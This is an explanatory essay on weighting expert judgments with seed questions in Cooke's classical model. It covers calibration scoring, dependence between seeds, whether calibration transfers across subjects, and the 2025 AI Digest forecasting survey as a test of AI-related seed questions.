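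Every seed takes time that the expert could spend on target questions. In the Great Lakes study, 13 of the 54 questions were seeds. If a question takes five minutes, going from ten seeds to forty adds two and a half hours for each expert, and busy specialists may refuse to take part or start to guess.

Language models don't get tired, so researchers can vary the number of seeds freely. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) did this in July with a panel of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several weaker ones. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic and professional multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each. Each model gave a probability for every option. The researchers weighted the models separately in each subject, based on the average log probability each had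 given to the correct answers on the seeds. The weighted panel answered 85.85% of the remaining questions correctly with five seeds per subject and 87.42% with fifty.

A simpler scheme gave each model a single weight based on the seeds from all subjects. It did better than the subject weights with five seeds per subject (86.52%) and worse with fifty (86.78%). Seeds from the right subject are more relevant, but when there were only five of them, the larger set from all subjects gave better weights. An analyst with only a few seeds close to the target could reasonably add some from neighboring fields.

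The gains from additional seeds were small, partly because the weights were fairly even, so errors in the scores had little effect. On MMLU-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average log score of −0.605 and GPT-5.4 had −1.151. The formula printed in Zheng and Zhang would give Claude about 1.7 times the weight of GPT-5.4, whereas the classical model gave Anna about 460 times the weight of Ben. Zheng and Zhang's seeds and targets also came from the same benchmark, a much closer match than an analyst of AI risk can expect. In their main test on the seven models, the best single model still answered slightly more questions correctly than the weighted panel, 87.97% against 87.78%.

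### Seeds that are too easy or too hard

Suppose the experts know the subject so well that every true answer falls within everyone's ranges, half above each expert's median and half below. With ten such seeds, every expert scores 0.55, so the calibration score cannot distinguish between them. With forty, the same pattern scores 0.04, which fails the conventional 5% test. Ranges that contain all forty answers are too wide, so easy seeds can count against cautious experts.

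Remembering the answers can hurt an expert's calibration score more than being cautious does. An expert who remembers all ten answers and gives each one as the median gets counts of 0, 10, 0 and 0, because an answer equal to the median counts in the bin below it. The resulting calibration score is about 0.001, compared with 0.002 for Ben, who missed six answers out of ten.

The information score doesn't show that a seed question was easy, because it depends on the interval around the whole panel's answers. If everyone knows a quantity to within 1%, that interval is also tiny, so an expert who knows it as well as the others scores no higher than on a question they all found very hard.

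Hard seeds can still separate experts on calibration, since some people admit their ignorance by giving wide ranges and others don't. They do more damage to the information score. In the earlier example of a percentage between 0 and 100, quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 scored about twice as much as quantiles of 30, 50 and 70. Suppose the quantity is instead a number of incidents, and a very unsure colleague gives an upper limit of 10,000. The interval then runs from about 0 to 10,000, and after the usual 10% extension at both ends the same two sets of quantiles score 5.49 and 4.87, a difference of only 13%. An analyst can limit this effect by measuring such quantities on a logarithmic scale.

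Sometimes the seeds are so hard that the whole panel fails. In one study that Calleo re-analyzed, 15 experts answered 21 questions about political violence, and all scored below 0.001. The classical model still produced weights because it doesn't require anyone to pass. One expert who scored just under 0.001 received 98.2% of the weight, and another who scored about 0.00002 received the rest. In about a fifth of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, no expert scored above 0.05. In 15 of the 33, a single expert received all the weight.

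### Whether the differences are luck

If so much depends on one or two people, the analyst needs to know that they did well through skill and not luck. *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?* (Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke, 2021) investigates the random expert hypothesis, which holds that differences in score come from random influences on the day and not from lasting traits of the experts. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) claims that every method of combining experts without looking at their performance assumes this hypothesis. That claim is too strong. An analyst can believe that some experts are better and still prefer equal weights, because ten seed questions may not identify them or because skill on the seed questions may not carry over to the target questions.

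They tested the hypothesis by scrambling panels. For each seed question, a computer shuffles the answers among the experts, so that each artificial expert may have one real person's answer to the first question and another's to the second. The panel's answers to each question stay the same, but any lasting trait of an expert is now spread across everyone. The computer repeats this many times, scores each scrambled panel, and compares the original panel with the results. If scores are only luck, the original panel should score much like the scrambled ones.

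A single panel rarely shows whether its experts differ by more than chance. Anna missed two of her ten answers and Ben missed six. If they missed none of the same questions, shuffling their answers between them would produce a split at least this uneven in 29% of cases, so the difference could be chance. Many panels together are more informative. Under the random expert hypothesis, which attributes differences between experts in a panel to chance, the original panels should be as likely to fall above the midpoint of their scrambled versions as below it. In *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) tested this hypothesis on data from 530 experts and 580 seed questions and rejected it.

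The rejection supports the classical model's assumption, as stated in Harkema's (2022) Delft thesis, that variation in performance comes at least partly from the experts' ability to quantify uncertainty. It does not establish how much of the gap between two particular experts is due to ability.

Scrambling would also reveal a trait that is not skill. If one panel member always expects more violence than the others, and all the seeds concern a year when violence rose everywhere, that person will do well on every question. Scrambling spreads the person's high estimates across the panel, so the original panel will differ from its scrambled versions and the random expert hypothesis will look false. Yet the person has made a single guess about the state of the world, which happened to be right. In a quiet year, the same guess would have led to bad estimates on every question.

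### One surprise, many wrong answers

The calibration score assumes that seeds are independent, but eight of the 21 seeds in the political violence study were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each for a different region of the world. If terrorism rose worldwide that year for reasons nobody foresaw, most of these eight true answers would lie above most experts' medians, and an expert who gave reasonable ranges could still look badly calibrated. This would affect everyone on the panel, because all the experts face the same true answers.

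In the extreme case, ten seeds are so dependent on each other that they amount to one, and the true answers all fall into the same bin. Even a perfectly calibrated expert then fails. The score is about 0.001 if that bin is one of the two inner ones, which happens nine times in ten, and practically zero if it is an outer one.

Cooke treats independence as something the client wants from experts, not as an assumption about how they think. An expert who saw the first few answers fall outside his or her ranges would widen the remaining ones, and the client wants experts who don't need to do this. Calleo shows that this demand is too strict. When seed questions share a cause, even an expert who makes the best use of the available evidence makes correlated errors, and only someone who knew the shared cause in advance could avoid them.

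Calleo simulated panels of six perfectly calibrated experts to see how much dependence between seeds matters. The seeds were points scattered over a square, and the closer two points were, the more closely their surprises agreed. About 5% of the experts should score below 0.05 by chance. The table gives the results for independent seeds and for the strongest dependence simulated. Its last column is the effective number of seeds, the number of independent seeds that would carry as much evidence. It is the actual number divided by the design effect, which measures how much the dependence inflates the test statistic on average.

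| Seeds | Calibrated experts below 0.05, independent seeds | Same, strongly dependent seeds | Effective number, strongly dependent seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 14.3% | 6.2 |
| 20 | 4.3% | 24.8% | 8.6 |
| 30 | 5.2% | 39.1% | 9.9 |
| 50 | 5.9% | 57.1% | 11.4 |
| 100 | 6.1% | 68.4% | 12.7 |

For a typical study with ten seeds, strong dependence raises the share of good experts who fail from 3% to 14%. The worst figure, 68%, is for a hundred seeds, nearly five times as many as any of the 45 studies used. The advice to use more seeds can therefore backfire if they are all of the same kind. Going from ten related seeds to a hundred roughly doubled the real evidence, but many more good experts failed.

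In the basic form of the correction, the analyst divides the test statistic by the design effect and calculates the score as before. Aspinall did the same arithmetic on Montserrat when he reduced the "power" of the test to make the weights more acceptable. Calleo gives the number a meaning, so the analyst can estimate it from the seed questions instead of choosing it to please the panel.

Dependent seed questions contain less evidence than independent ones, and correcting the test for dependence cannot make up for this. If an expert's 90% ranges are only 65% as wide as they should be, the test detects the overconfidence 65% of the time with thirty independent seeds, but only 34% of the time with thirty moderately dependent seeds and a perfect correction.

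Dependence also affects generalists more than specialists. Calleo simulated calibrated generalists, who knew only how much the quantities usually vary, and calibrated specialists, who had some evidence about each one. With twenty strongly dependent seeds, about a quarter of the generalists had an uncorrected score below 0.05. Specialists are affected less because their evidence lets them partly anticipate how the quantities will differ from their usual values.

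In the simulations, the corrected weights did about as well as the uncorrected ones on new questions, or slightly worse. Scores that are too low for everyone still rank the bad experts last, and losing a sound generalist does little harm if a sound specialist remains. The choice of cut-off mattered more. Weights without a cut-off reduced the error of the equal-weighted pool by 13% to 19%. Weights with the usual optimized cut-off, which gave almost all the weight to one or two experts, ranged from 6% better than equal weights to 1% worse. The experts were simulated, but the result suggests that twenty seed questions are too few for choosing a cut-off.

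### What dependence did to real studies

Calleo tested how the results of the 45 real studies would change under several design effects. With the seeds counted in full, 75% of the 453 experts scored below 0.05. If the seeds were worth half their number, 53% would. The weights changed less, because the model usually relies on one or two experts whose order stays the same. Still, if ten seeds were worth eight, more than 5% of the weight would move in 13 of the 45 studies, and up to a third would move in one of them. If ten were worth five, more than 5% would move in 20 studies, and a different expert would have the largest weight in four.

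These figures show how fragile the weights are, but not how dependent the seeds were. To examine dependence, Calleo used three studies whose seeds measure similar quantities in different regions and periods. The method first ranks each expert's seeds by how high the true answer fell within that expert's stated distribution. If seeds from the same region or period tend to have similar ranks, the same surprises probably affected them. Guessing too low on everything would otherwise look like dependence, but it doesn't change an expert's ranks.

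| Study | Seeds | Effective number, main estimate | Effective number, other specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence, 15 experts | 21 | 11 | 8 to 15 |
| Terrorism and conflict, 8 experts | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 |
| Oil markets and growth, 6 experts | 20 | 11 | 8 to 14 |

In the oil study, the correction raised the best expert's score from 0.011 to 0.107 and a second expert's weight from zero to 16.5%. In the study of terrorism and conflict, one expert's score rose from 0.015 to 0.079 and their weight from 14% to 22%. The political violence panel still did badly after the correction. Some of these changes depend on which features the analyst treats as linking the seed questions, so Calleo calls the terrorism expert's improvement a sensitivity result rather than a firm rehabilitation.

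The ranges in the last column are wide because the data look the same whether one surprise moved every true answer upward or every expert tended to guess low, and better statistics can't separate the two. In all three studies, the estimated reach of the dependence hit the limit Calleo had set, so the limit partly determined the result.

### A ceiling for related AI questions

When every pair of seeds is related, adding more of them eventually stops helping. Let N be the number of seeds and ρ the smallest correlation between the surprises on any two of them. For experts who give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, Calleo shows that the design effect is at least 1 + 0.271 × ρ × (N − 1). The factor of 0.271 is there because the classical model records only which of four bins an answer fell into, and this hides part of the dependence. Dividing N by the design effect gives the most that the seeds can be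 worth:

effective number ≤ N / (1 + 0.271 × ρ × (N − 1))

As the number of seeds N grows, the 1 in the denominator becomes negligible and N cancels out, leaving a ceiling of 3.684 / ρ. For a correlation of 0.25, the ceiling is about 15.

A hypothetical set of 20 seeds for a panel on AI risk might ask for the best score that any AI system will have reached on each of 20 benchmarks by the end of next year. The same few model releases would decide all 20 answers, even if the benchmarks covered subjects as varied as programming, mathematics and biology. If one company's next model were much stronger than people expected, most of the scores would be above most of the experts' medians. With a smallest correlation of 0.5, the 20 seeds would count for at most 7.4 independent ones.

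The effective number of independent seeds is even lower. The formula for a set of exactly 20 gives at most 5.6, and the further terms of Calleo's calculation reduce this to about four if every pair has a correlation of exactly 0.5. Four independent seeds would rarely reveal poor calibration. An expert who did as badly on all 20 as Ben did on ten, with 12 true answers outside the 90% ranges, would pass with a corrected score of about 0.11. Treating the seeds as independent would give the same expert a score of about one in a million.

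The analyst can do better by drawing the seeds from largely unrelated groups. In the next table, the correlation is still 0.5 within each group and is assumed to be zero between groups.

| How the 20 seeds are arranged | Effective number |
|---|---|
| One group of 20 | 4.0 |
| Four unrelated groups of five | 10.8 |
| Ten unrelated pairs | 16.5 |

For AI, such groups might be benchmark scores, the time companies take to fix reported flaws, electricity use by data centers, and results from biology laboratories. Some of these are less relevant to the target than benchmark scores and some are more relevant, so the analyst may have to trade relevance against independence. The groups aren't fully independent, since a very strong model could affect all of them.

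The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. Analysts could estimate it as Calleo did, by noting the benchmark type, developer and date for each seed and checking whether similar seeds produced similar surprises. That approach would miss a surprise that hit all 20 seeds at once, which is the main worry here. Calleo suggests looking at earlier values of the same quantities. For AI, this would mean comparing each benchmark's results in past half-years with what forecasters or a simple trend line predicted, and checking whether the errors on different benchmarks rose and fell together. The check uses errors rather than scores because two benchmarks' scores can both climb every year without a shared surprise, if everyone expected the climb.

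There is little data for estimating this correlation, because benchmarks stop being useful within a few years. With ten half-years of data on two benchmarks, an estimated correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. Adding more benchmarks from the same ten periods would narrow the interval only a little, since they would reflect the same model releases. An analyst would have to calculate the weights for several plausible correlations and check whether the same experts get the most weight each time.

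## Whether good calibration on one subject carries over to another

Almanac questions would remove most of the difficulties described so far. Their supply is unlimited, their answers are known, and misjudging the height of a dam is unrelated to misjudging the age of a university, so a hundred of them would provide nearly as much evidence as a hundred independent seeds. If calibration were a general trait, an analyst could use them to test a panel of AI experts and skip the search for seeds about AI.

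Colson and Cooke warn against assuming that good calibration on one subject carries over to another. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, also see no reason to believe that people who do well at one type of task will do well at another. But they know of no formal study that compares practice questions on neutral topics with practice questions from the experts' own field.

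### A general quiz and a software quiz

A study of software costs comes close to that comparison. The US Department of Defense must estimate the cost of large systems long before they are finished, and the experts it relies on tend to be overconfident. Goldenson and Stoddard (2013), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment*, tested ways of training such experts at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their 36 volunteers were mostly graduate students with industrial experience, plus a few of the institute's staff and eight members of a cost-estimation class in Melbourne.

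Fourteen people answered four sets of 20 general-knowledge questions, such as the wingspan of a Boeing 747 or the year of Harvard's founding. Twenty-nine people answered three sets of ten questions about open-source programs, typically how many lines of code a program contained or how many person-years of work had gone into it. Seven people did both. For each question, participants gave a range that they were 90% certain contained the answer. After each set, the trainers went through the correct answers and suggested ways to improve, such as thinking first about why one's guess might be wrong.

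The table shows the median participant's results on the first and last sets. Error is the distance from the middle of the range to the true answer. Both error and width are percentages of the true answer.

| | General quiz, first set | General quiz, last set | Software quiz, first set | Software quiz, last set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers inside the 90% range | 40% | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| Error | 46% | 24% | 88% | 19% |
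| Width of the range | 50% | 83% | 31% | 48% |

At the start, people chosen for their familiarity with software did much worse on questions about software than on questions about aircraft and universities, partly because the software questions were harder. A program can have a few thousand lines of code or several million, whereas everyone knows that a jumbo jet's wingspan is neither 20 feet nor 2,000.

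The starting width of 31% is also narrow partly because the measure divides the width of a range by the true answer, which makes people who guess far too low look precise. Suppose a program has 100,000 lines and a participant says 5,000 to 20,000. The top of that range is four times the bottom, but its width is only 15% of the true answer, and its midpoint is off by about 88%. Another participant who says 60,000 to 140,000 gets a width of 80%, even though the midpoint is exactly right.

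The improvement on the software quiz reflects changes in the questions as well as the training. The second and third sets described each program in more detail, and participants also received tables of similar programs. One description listed Mercurial, a tool for tracking changes to code, at 152,551 lines and 39 person-years of work, or about 3,900 lines per person-year. The ratio is about 3,300 for Google's Chromium browser and 3,700 for a Mozilla calendar. Anyone who noticed this pattern could use a program's size to make a good estimate of the work behind it. One participant reported using a ratio of 3,000 to 4,500, and another remembered rough values from the previous set. These people had learned something about software, but that doesn't show that they had become better judges of their own uncertainty.

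### What carried over from the general quiz

The seven people who did both quizzes took the general one a day before the software one. Goldenson and Stoddard compared them with seven others from the same group who took only the software quiz. Those with general training gave wider ranges on the software questions, and these contained the true answer more often in all three sets, although the gap had narrowed by the third. Their estimates were slightly closer to the true answers in the first and third sets and slightly further away in the second, but none of these differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

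Practice with questions about dams and aircraft seems to have taught people to widen their ranges, and the habit carried over to software, though their knowledge of software stayed the same. The evidence is thin because each group had only seven people, and only one of the three differences in how many correct answers fell within people's ranges was significant at the 5% level. Participation was voluntary, so the people who came on both days may have been more careful to begin with. Applying the habit also took some effort. One of the seven wrote of going "back to my bad habits" on the first software set before widening the ranges again.

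The results for all participants also suggest that the width of people's ranges is separate from their knowledge. In all seven sets, wider ranges tended to contain more of the correct answers. Goldenson and Stoddard measured this with gamma, which compares participants two at a time, and found values from 0.47 to 0.76. A gamma of 0.5 means that the person with the wider ranges had more answers inside them in three out of four pairs, leaving out ties. In most sets, the number of answers inside a person's ranges was weakly linked to how close that person came to the answers.

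In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 training sessions, each with 200 probability judgments followed by detailed feedback. Nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. People can apparently learn quickly that they are overconfident, but this does not improve their calibration on every kind of judgment.

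*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared two kinds of feedback. Telling students how their confidence compared with their results improved their calibration. Teaching them about the subject made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but also more overconfident. Hanea and colleagues point out that such evidence comes from undergraduates and nobody has shown that training and feedback work in a full elicitation with experts. They think it prudent to give experts practice questions of both kinds.

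### Whether people keep their rank

Performance weighting depends on the experts who do best on the seed questions also doing best on the target questions. Even if a general quiz made everyone more careful, it could still rank the experts in the wrong order.

Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, found some evidence that overconfidence is a general trait, since some people were consistently more overconfident than others across three experiments. Overconfidence also varied with the subject and form of the questions. People were only slightly overconfident when choosing between two answers but very overconfident when stating ranges. An analyst would therefore learn little about how experts set their 5% and 95% quantiles from a quiz of two-choice questions, even if the quiz covered the right subject.

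The advice against using almanac questions in the classical model draws on a Dutch experiment. In *Calibration and Information in Expert Resolution*, Cooke, Mendel and Thijs (1988) gave general-knowledge and technical questions to experienced and inexperienced technicians. The experienced technicians did no better than the inexperienced ones on the general-knowledge questions, and scores on those questions did not predict scores on the technical ones.

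Low correlations between short tests are hard to interpret, however. Suppose that, over the long run, people's 90% ranges contain the right answer 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people. Two ten-question tests of the same skill would then correlate at only about 0.5, because luck accounts for about half of the variation in scores on each. With 80 questions in each test, the correlation would be about 0.9. A weak correlation between a short general quiz and a short technical one therefore does not rule out a common trait. With only seven people, as in the software study, even an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.9.

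Forecasting tournaments provide much longer tests. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) describes one in which thousands of volunteers forecast elections, conflicts, economic figures and other world events over several years. Individuals' accuracy correlated at about 0.65 from one year to the next. About 70% of the superforecasters, the generalists with the best records, kept that rank the following year. No one is a specialist in all those subjects, so some of the skill must be general.

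That skill comes partly from effort, though. The best forecasters looked things up and revised their forecasts often over weeks or months, which an expert in a two-hour elicitation cannot do. Nearly all the questions also had the same form and resolved within about a year, so doing consistently well on them is weak evidence that someone can judge a risk decades away. Later tournaments compared superforecasters with specialists on AI questions.

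In Zheng and Zhang's more recent study of language models, described earlier, a model's general record was almost as useful for setting its weight as its record in the relevant subject. This is only weak evidence of a general trait, because all the questions had the same format.

### Experts on their own ground

Another problem with almanac questions is that people know they are guessing. An AI researcher has no reputation to defend on the height of the Hoover Dam and loses nothing by giving a wide range. The same researcher is more tempted to give a narrow range on a subject where colleagues expect them to know the answer.

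McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked information-technology professionals and University of California, San Diego, students about both the computer industry and the university, so each group was expert on one subject and not the other. Experts' ranges were centered closer to the true answers but were also narrower. These effects canceled out, so experts were about as overconfident as novices. Spence, in *Problem problem solver characteristics affecting the calibration of judgments*, reports a similar pattern for a complex real-world problem. Experts gave more accurate best estimates and narrower ranges than novices, but their greater accuracy did not justify the narrower ranges.

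Correcting experts' ranges with a general quiz, instead of weighting the experts, can fall far short when the target questions are harder than the quiz, as questions about future AI systems are likely to be. The correction would mean, for example, doubling the target ranges of someone whose quiz ranges were half as wide as they should be. In the software study, ranges caught 40% of the answers on the first general set and 10% on the first software set. If errors follow a normal distribution centered on the true answer, the general ranges were about a third as wide as they should have been, and the software ranges about a thirteenth. Tripling the software ranges would have raised the share of answers caught from 10% to only about 29%. The exact figures don't mean much, because the two groups overlapped only in part and the software questions were unusually hard.

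### Weights from questions outside the field

Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2021), in *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, tested how the classical model performs when many of the seed questions lie outside the subject of the target questions. They scored the weighted combinations of expert judgments on questions that they had not used to set the weights.

Performance weights beat equal weights on the product of calibration and information but did no better on calibration alone, so the gain must have come mainly from narrower combined ranges. Whether the weights came from relevant or irrelevant seed questions made no appreciable difference.

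This last result could mean that neither set of seeds identified people who would be well calibrated on new questions. Both sets could still have favored people who habitually give narrow ranges, since that habit may well carry over between subjects, as widening did in the software study. The result could also mean that calibration is a general trait, which any seeds will reveal, but the absence of any gain in calibration fits the first explanation better. Hemming and colleagues also found that experts could not adapt their knowledge to vastly different subjects, which counts against a general trait.

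They advise analysts who can't find relevant seeds to use equal weights and look for other ways to improve the judgments. Relevant seeds did no better than irrelevant ones in their comparison, so the same caution applies to relevant seeds. They also found that how well weights performed on the questions used to set them was a poor guide to how well they performed on new, irrelevant questions. An analyst who weighted AI experts by an almanac quiz could therefore report an excellent score for the panel on that quiz, but the score would be little evidence of how accurate the panel's estimates of AI risk were.

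Analysts can improve judgments without any known answers by checking coherence, the degree to which a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability. An expert who gives a 10% chance of a cyberattack that costs at least $1 billion and a 15% chance of one that costs at least $10 billion has made a mistake, because any attack that costs at least $10 billion also costs at least $1 billion. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, cites earlier research in which giving more weight to coherent people made combined probabilities more accurate, on subjects that included sports, economics and presidential elections. Analysts can run this check on the target questions themselves, so it doesn't matter whether skill carries over from another subject. The check is weak, however, because someone who gives a 1% chance of disaster can be as coherent as someone who gives 90%.

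### Trends that stop holding

Experts on AI must also judge when past trends will stop holding, and ordinary seed questions hardly test this. Suppose a trend breaks in one question out of 20 and one expert always extrapolates. Her 90% ranges catch 90% of the answers when the trend holds and none when it breaks, so she misses 14.5% of the answers instead of 10%. Ten seed questions have a 60% chance of including no break. It would take roughly 300 independent seed questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this overconfidence at the conventional 5% significance level. If the target question is about a break, such as the first AI-caused disaster of its kind, her flaw matters more than anything the seed questions measured.

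An analyst could write a quiz in which more trends break. Experts might see old, unlabeled data series, such as a country's coal output or the price of a metal, and estimate the value ten years after the last one shown. If half of the series broke, an expert who always extrapolates would miss about 55% of the answers and would probably fail after ten questions. But the quiz would also favor people who expect a break everywhere, and nobody knows what proportion of breaks would be right for AI. At best, it would show whether experts allow for surprises. An expert has to know the field to recognize signs of a break in AI, such as developers running out of training data or finding a better method.

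A general quiz can therefore test how wide people make their ranges on subjects where they know they are guessing. It can't test what they know about AI, and it can test only crudely whether they allow for breaks in a trend. It is useful as a warm-up, because the habit of giving wider ranges seems to carry over, at least from one day to the next. It could also identify people who don't understand what a 90% range is, so that the analyst can explain it again before they answer the main questions. Seed questions used to weight estimates of AI risk need to test knowledge of AI.

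## Benchmark, compute and revenue facts as seeds in the 2025 AI Digest survey

Companies, research groups and pollsters regularly publish figures about AI, and an analyst can turn any future figure into a seed question. AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, in effect tested this idea. At the end of 2024 it invited people to forecast eleven facts about AI as they would stand on 31 December 2025. The organizers wanted to know how surprising the year would be and did not use the scores to weight anyone's views on risk. But the outcomes are now known, and there is a record of the problems in settling them.

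### Who answered, and how they did

According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, respondents could skip any question, and 421 people remained after the organizers filtered the data. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analyzed the results with the organizers and found that 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would turn out extremely badly for humanity. An analyst recruiting a panel on AI risk would want more senior people and a wider range of views.

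| Fact at the end of 2025 | Value given at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (an expert's reference solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
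| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |
| OpenAI rates a model Medium or higher on cybersecurity risk | Low | 60% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model High or higher on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Medium | 30% likely | Yes |
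| OpenAI rates a model High or higher on persuasion | Medium | 40% likely | None, category dropped |
| OpenAI rates a model Medium or higher on autonomy | Low | 65% likely | Yes |

The median forecaster did well on most of the benchmarks. The largest misses were on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low, and OSWorld, where it was about 13 points too low. The median forecast for revenue was about half the outcome, and the one for public concern was about three times too high.

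The ranges show the same split. Between 111 and 149 people gave a valid 80% range for each numerical question. On the five benchmarks, 87%, 87%, 70%, 86% and 77% of these ranges contained the outcome, or 81% pooled, almost exactly the 80% expected with good calibration. The share was 58% on revenue and 73% on public concern, or 65% pooled. Everyone forecast the same questions, so these percentages rest on only seven outcomes.

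Using only the five benchmarks as seeds would have made the respondents look well calibrated and hidden their error on revenue. A question about AI-caused harm is closer to the revenue question than to the benchmark questions, because harm depends on what people do with AI systems as well as on what the systems can do. The two social forecasts also missed in opposite directions, so being more or less excited about AI would not have corrected both.

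Epoch AI suggests that the respondents had poorer data to extrapolate from on social questions. Their written reasons suggest that having to guess how companies would behave also made forecasting harder, even for a benchmark. Many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny, and this lowered their forecasts. Binksmith and colleagues also found that answers to most of the questions were positively correlated, so some people were bullish on everything, which makes their forecasts more accurate in a year of fast progress.

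### Early and late timelines, same score

The survey's seeds could not help settle the dispute over how soon human-level AI will arrive, which would have been useful for an elicitation on AI risk. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the first group had a mean score of −0.014 and the second 0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that small would often arise by chance (p = 0.39).

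The early group tended to give higher forecasts than the later group, for instance on FrontierMath, but was no more or less accurate. The benchmark results therefore support both groups' dates equally, although AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that, since the respondents were about right on benchmarks, one might "naively" conclude that their median date of 2030 is about right too.

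Epoch AI explains that someone may expect human-level AI late because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, or because they think high scores mean little. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued publicly for timelines of several decades, while Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organizers, had a median of around 2031. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks mean. Two such people could give identical ranges for every benchmark and still be decades apart on the target question. A seed that distinguished them would have to concern the step they dispute, such as how much a model with a given score speeds up real work.

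### A good forecast made of two bad ones

The survey's apparent best result, a FrontierMath forecast of 40% against an outcome of 40.7%, was partly an accident. On 20 December 2024, three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it solved about a quarter of the problems, up from a previous best of 2%. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Epoch AI puts the early median about 30 points below the eventual outcome and the later one about 10 points above it, so pooling the two groups gave a forecast close to the outcome.

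An analyst who used these answers to weight respondents would have penalized people for replying promptly. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, registered her answers on 13 December, a week too soon, but still finished third. In a review of her answers in Planned Obsolescence, she finds that FrontierMath was the only benchmark on which she had not been too optimistic.

The information that AI Digest gave respondents had errors too. It listed 35% as the best Cybench score because the organizers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for another model. Respondents who trusted that figure started ten points too low. For SWE-bench Verified, the organizers added newer figures several weeks in, so some respondents reasoned from 55% and others from about 72%. The higher figure did not count under the survey's rules, because it took the best of five attempts and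 the rules allowed one. In a real elicitation, the analyst should question everyone within a day or two and give them all the same checked sheet of current values.

### Answers that would not stay settled

AI Digest first settled the OSWorld question at 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. An expert whose 90% range ended at 70% would have been right at first and wrong afterward. The change also moved the result above the human baseline, since computer science students had completed 72.4% of the tasks. On the prediction site Manifold, *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* used AI Digest as its source and resolved to 70–80%. Under the first figure, it would have resolved to 60–70%. Epoch AI adds that OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and that a tenth of the tasks use live web data, so scores from different months are not fully comparable.

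The RE-Bench question asked for the best average over seven tasks, but the outcome of 1.13 comes from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. If the model had scored 0.5 on each of the other two, its seven-task average would have been 0.95, and if it had scored 1.8 on each, 1.32. Epoch AI also notes that nobody had run two other strong models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on the benchmark, so the best available system may have done better. The Cybench result left out one of its 40 tasks. According to Cotra, the 82% is 32 out of 39, because Anthropic had not rebuilt the fortieth.

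The risk-level questions depended on a scale that OpenAI defined in its Preparedness Framework and applied itself. In April 2025 the company replaced the framework with a version that had no persuasion category, and the persuasion question was never resolved. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would also go unresolved because the new framework tracked that risk differently, but it appears as a Yes in the final tally.

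That decision affects the score more than any single forecast did. The Brier score, a common measure for yes-or-no forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. With cybersecurity and autonomy alone, the median forecasts of 60% and 65% score a respectable 0.14. Adding the third question, with a 30% forecast and a Yes outcome, raises the score to 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%.

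### Benchmarks that broke in 2026

The survey's FrontierMath outcome still stands as a score, but the test behind it had errors. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the second version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the order of the models broadly the same. A seed about which of two models will score higher should therefore survive a correction better than one about a model's score.

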